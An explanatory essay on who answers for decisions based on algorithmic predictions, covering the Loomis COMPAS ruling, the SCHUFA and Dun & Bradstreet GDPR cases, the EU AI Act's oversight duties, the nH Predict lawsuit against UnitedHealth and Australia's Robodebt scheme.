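Ozer and colleagues quote the legal scholar Harry Surden, who expects judges to adopt a prediction system's recommendation, because they can then point to the score. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system's warning that a pupil might be suicidal, because he could be liable if he was wrong.

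In the first experiment, the judge received slightly more blame when she had advice than when she had none, whether or not she followed it. An official who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore have a small reason not to look at a prediction, even a very good one.

An institution can ease this dilemma by agreeing, before anyone knows the outcome, on what counts as a reasonable decision. A court might require a judge to check that the software has been tested on a group the defendant belongs to, look for important facts the software lacked, and write down her reasons. If she does this properly, the court shouldn't blame her for the outcome, whether she followed the score or overrode it. The public may still blame her, but the court will have a principled reason to defend her.

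### What an accountable delegation would record

Such a standard works only if people can later find out who decided what. Before the court in the drunk-driving case started using the software, it could have recorded:

1. **Who chose the system**, and who had the power to refuse it.
2. **Which cases it is for**, such as adults whose full criminal records are available.
3. **What evidence supported the choice**, including error rates on the court's own past cases and who measured them.
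4. **Who may override it**, on what grounds, and with how much time and information.
5. **Who reviews its errors**, how often, and what results would make the court stop using it.

The second entry might have prevented the death, because somebody would have had to ask whether the software had full records for defendants from the neighbouring state.

The court would also need a log of each case, showing the version of the software, the score, what the judge saw and what she decided. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that such an audit trail provides the evidence needed to hold a commander to account and doesn't absolve her. It adds that AI systems can record more objectively than people which options a commander rejected. However, a log showing that a warning appeared on a screen doesn't show that anyone thought about it.

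A record of who is responsible can also create a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. A court could name the judge as responsible for every error while giving her only three minutes and a one-word rating to work with. To avoid this, whoever draws up the record should ask what each named person could do to prevent a mistake.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Somebody would then have to answer for any harm, and a senior official would have a strong reason to examine the system before approving it. But accepting the consequences of a mistake doesn't make her guilty of it. If she took every reasonable precaution, she may owe the victims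 an explanation, and perhaps her resignation, without deserving their blame.

### Keeping score in public

Public scorekeeping, as in forecasting tournaments, might seem to make a machine accountable. Ferreira thinks that when nobody can follow how a process works, people have to judge it by its results. A long public record lets them do this without blaming a forecaster for one unlucky prediction.

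Scorekeeping meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because a forecasting agent can give reasons and answer questions, and the public can judge its scores. It doesn't meet the requirement that the agent face consequences. If an agent does badly, its customers may leave or its developers may replace it, but the company bears those losses because the agent has nothing to lose. Scorekeeping therefore makes the company accountable rather than the agent. This weakens the practical force of Mizrahi's argument that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable, since users can still hold the company accountable for the agent's record.

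A good score also doesn't explain a particular mistake to the people harmed by it. The pedestrian's family wants to know why the judge released this driver, and they can learn very little about that from the software's average error over thousands of other defendants.

Scorekeeping works even less well if a company can escape a bad record. It could enter ten bots in a tournament, advertise the one that did best, and bring back the others under new names. The organisers can prevent this by publishing every result under the company's name, including results from withdrawn bots.

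## What courts and laws require of people who act on predictions

When a dispute about a prediction reaches a court, the judges have to determine who made the decision. In Wisconsin, a judge who reads a risk score still makes the decision, but in the European Union, the company that produced a score can count as having made it.

### A score that a judge may consider

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. Citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, the judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

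Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

The judges said that Loomis could have corrected any inaccuracies, because he could see his scores and the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). They also reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, because men reoffend more often.

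Loomis's second argument resembles Geddes's objection that scores displace what a court knows about the individual. The judges said that a sentence determined by the score might violate his right to an individual sentence, but that a score considered along with other facts gives a judge more information. They therefore ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

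Any report containing a COMPAS score must now warn the judge in writing that the tool's maker keeps its formula secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders' risk too high. The report must also disclose that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its maker designed it for prison and probation staff rather than for sentencing.

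Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

### Why a warning may change little

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply in a close case. Suppose a judge is undecided between probation and prison, and a high score leads her to choose prison. She considered many factors, but the score determined the result. If a score may never change the result, she has no reason to read it.

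The court's limits also conflict with one of the uses it allows. Judges may use a low score to give someone an alternative to prison, but that is a decision about whether to imprison them. The rules would be consistent if scores could only help defendants, but the court didn't say that.

The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica, in a report Urban Milwaukee published as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal. The trial judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weak evidence. He gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) points out that people are extremely poor at recognising what has influenced them.

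Other critics focus on secrecy. Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, describes the scoring system as a black box protected by trade secrecy. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that a judge who doesn't know the reasons for a prediction can't give it the right weight, so human supervision can't make up for an unsuitable tool.

Loomis's case shows how this can happen. COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history. The trial judge treated Loomis's history as one reason to rule out probation and the score as another, and said the score reinforced his view, so he may largely have been counting the same arrests twice. None of the required warnings covers this mistake, although it is the one judges are most likely to make when they combine a score with other evidence.

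Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the Supreme Court didn't understand COMPAS. The judges repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it. She would have required sentencing judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would demand more of judges than a warning, which they can read without acting on it.

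### When producing the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks scores for how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data the company held about her. It disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

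The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument by SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score, that a score is only preparation for a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

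The judges were worried that people would be left without protection if only the bank counted as making a decision. OQ could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but could refuse to explain on the grounds that it had made no decision. The ruling places the duty to explain on the party that has the information. The data protection lawyer Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must now comply, "rather than just" the lender.

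Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the maker of the score must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

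According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another. This means the legal duties of the score's maker depend partly on conduct it doesn't control, though it could ask its customers how they use the scores.

The European court's test is still better than Wisconsin's in one respect, because the European court looked at what usually happened after a low score, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted a judge's account of his own reasoning. A bank can't easily avoid the European test by having an employee sign each refusal if the refusals still follow the score in almost every case.

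Agreement with a score doesn't prove deference to it. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its officers may be copying the score, or they may be reaching the same view from the applicants' files. To find out, the bank could have officers judge a sample of these files without seeing the score. If they refuse only 70 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, the score probably accounts for most of the other 27 refusals.

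### What the person scored is entitled to know

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A later case about what this means began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

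According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Simply sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because she probably couldn't understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

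A bank with a 10% cut-off might tell the loan applicant with a 12% risk of default that his score would have been 8% without two missed payments in March. If he made those payments, he now knows what to dispute. A company can produce this kind of explanation even for an opaque system, by changing one input and running the system again. But the explanation doesn't show that missed payments are a good guide to default, so the applicant can correct his data more easily than he can challenge the model.

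A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides the request by weighing the company's interests against the customer's. In Wisconsin, by contrast, neither Loomis nor the judge who sentenced him could find out how COMPAS weighted the facts.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Both European rulings apply an existing data protection law. The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply to "high-risk" systems before anyone complains. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not its accuracy. The category includes software that scores people for credit, sorts job applications or marks exams.

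The Act divides the work between the provider, which makes a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's main duty here is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule on human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

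- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

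The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the regulator. When a listed system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is being used.

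None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as reasons that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies needed to assess systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
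|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses | Credit scoring, recruitment, education, law enforcement, courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply either way. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting the Act's oversight duties, while a competitor with a newer and perhaps better model has to meet them. The amendments also weakened a general duty to ensure staff understand AI. But Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet the stricter requirements on competence and training.

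The European Commission's *AI Act* lists individual crime prediction among the practices prohibited since February 2025. The ban covers assessments based solely on profiling or on someone's personality. Police may still use a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

### A forecast of how long patients need care

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. The case concerns nH Predict, software that uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families say UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says the insurer stopped paying after 19 days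 of therapy, and that they then paid for his care themselves until he died about a year later.

The complaint alleges that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate and disciplined those who didn't. For an estimate of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the allegation is true, employees had the formal power to override the prediction but could hardly ever use it. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says staff use it as a guide to what care a patient may need, and base decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

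The complaint also claims that the software has an error rate of over 90%, because patients won more than nine in ten appeals. But by the complaint's own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they probably have unusually strong cases, so their success is very weak evidence of how often the other refusals were wrong. It does suggest that many patients with good cases may never appeal, so a right of appeal is a poor way to find the system's mistakes.

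In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could ask whether the company had kept its promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. The ruling left the insurer, rather than the employees who sent the refusals, to answer the allegations, and didn't decide whether they were true.

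The surviving claims don't depend on the software being inaccurate. If UnitedHealth promised that a doctor would make the decision and let software make it instead, it broke the contract even if every estimate was right. But a patient whose estimate was right may have trouble showing that the breach harmed her.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The government took each person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or face a debt.

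Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system therefore calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 of income.

Robodebt estimated past income rather than forecasting anything, but officials presumed its estimates were correct unless someone proved otherwise, as people often do with predictions. Staff had previously checked income discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers. Robodebt left most of this work to recipients, who might need payslips from years earlier.

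In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated by averaging alone might have no legal basis. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about this. Morrison rejects the finding.

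From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. Each ruling helped one person, while the system kept sending the same kind of demand to thousands of others. The scheme ended only after a test case in the Federal Court in 2019.

The consequences have fallen mostly on the government rather than on individual officials. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and settled a class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of departments, had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total, but it couldn't punish those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people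 the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

Anyone could check Robodebt's arithmetic, so nobody could plausibly have blamed a learning machine that its makers didn't understand. Robodebt therefore wasn't a responsibility gap of the kind philosophers debate. Officials had been warned and had the power to stop the scheme, but it was hard to get the institution to admit its mistake.

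### The human, the maker or the institution

Courts and legislators seldom say which theory of knowledge they hold, but their rules make more sense under some of the four positions than others.

| Case or law | Who has to answer | Position it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | The judge | Total evidence view |
| SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The maker of the score | Some judgements should not be left to prediction |
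| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The maker and the institution using the system | Instrument view |
| nH Predict | The insurer, if the families prove their claims | Total evidence view |
| Robodebt | The government, and some officials | Instrument view |

Under Loomis, the judge has to weigh the score together with the other evidence. This approach is weak because it makes her responsible for weighing a score without letting her examine how it is calculated. If the score is wrong, she may be blamed in place of the company that kept its formula secret.

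The European rulings put more responsibility on the maker of the score, which can explain and correct it. The GDPR starts from the principle that a machine alone shouldn't make certain decisions about people, however accurate it is, but it allows wide exceptions. The weakness of this model is that the maker lacks some of the bank's information. SCHUFA can correct its own data, but only the bank may know that an applicant starts a better-paid job next week.

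Holding the institution responsible suits cases like Robodebt, where a policy caused the harm and no single employee could have prevented it. The institution can also afford to compensate people. But taxpayers fund the compensation, so it may not deter the officials who design the next scheme.

The AI Act regulates prediction systems much as safety law regulates dangerous machines, by requiring instructions, trained operators, monitoring and a stop button. This fits the instrument view. But people overseeing a credit-scoring system also have to know when to override a score, and for that they need evidence about the applicant as well as the system.

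None of these rules adopts preemption. A bank that accepted the track-record argument would follow a reliable score every time, and under the SCHUFA ruling that would make the score an automated decision. The law lets the bank believe the score but gives applicants a right to contest the result.

### Checks that nobody has to test

Several of these rules require or encourage a human check without evidence that it improves decisions. The Wisconsin court cited guidance that predicted prison and probation staff would disagree with a risk tool in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it when appropriate. The court offered no evidence that these overrides are usually right. In the later study of bail decisions, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

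The GDPR's right to human intervention has better support, because the person affected can also give her own view. She may have information that the system lacked, such as that a debt on her file belongs to somebody else. Overrides have helped when people had such information, but only if they used it well.

Article 14 of the AI Act is harder to defend on the evidence. It requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily check such a requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is similarly hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that staff attended a course on automation bias, but not that they think about it when they see a score.

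Regulators could instead ask for evidence that human reviewers catch errors. An employer that uses software to sort job applications could add 50 applications that the software is known to have rated wrongly and count how many its staff correct. If staff correct only three, the employer's oversight isn't effective, whatever training they have had. The test should also include some correct ratings that look surprising, because staff who reversed every rating would correct all 50 errors.

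Planted cases can't show whether staff are right to override the software in real cases. To find out, the employer has to compare the job performance of people its staff chose despite the software's advice with that of people the software recommended. This may take a year or more, but the Act lets most deployers delete their logs after six months.
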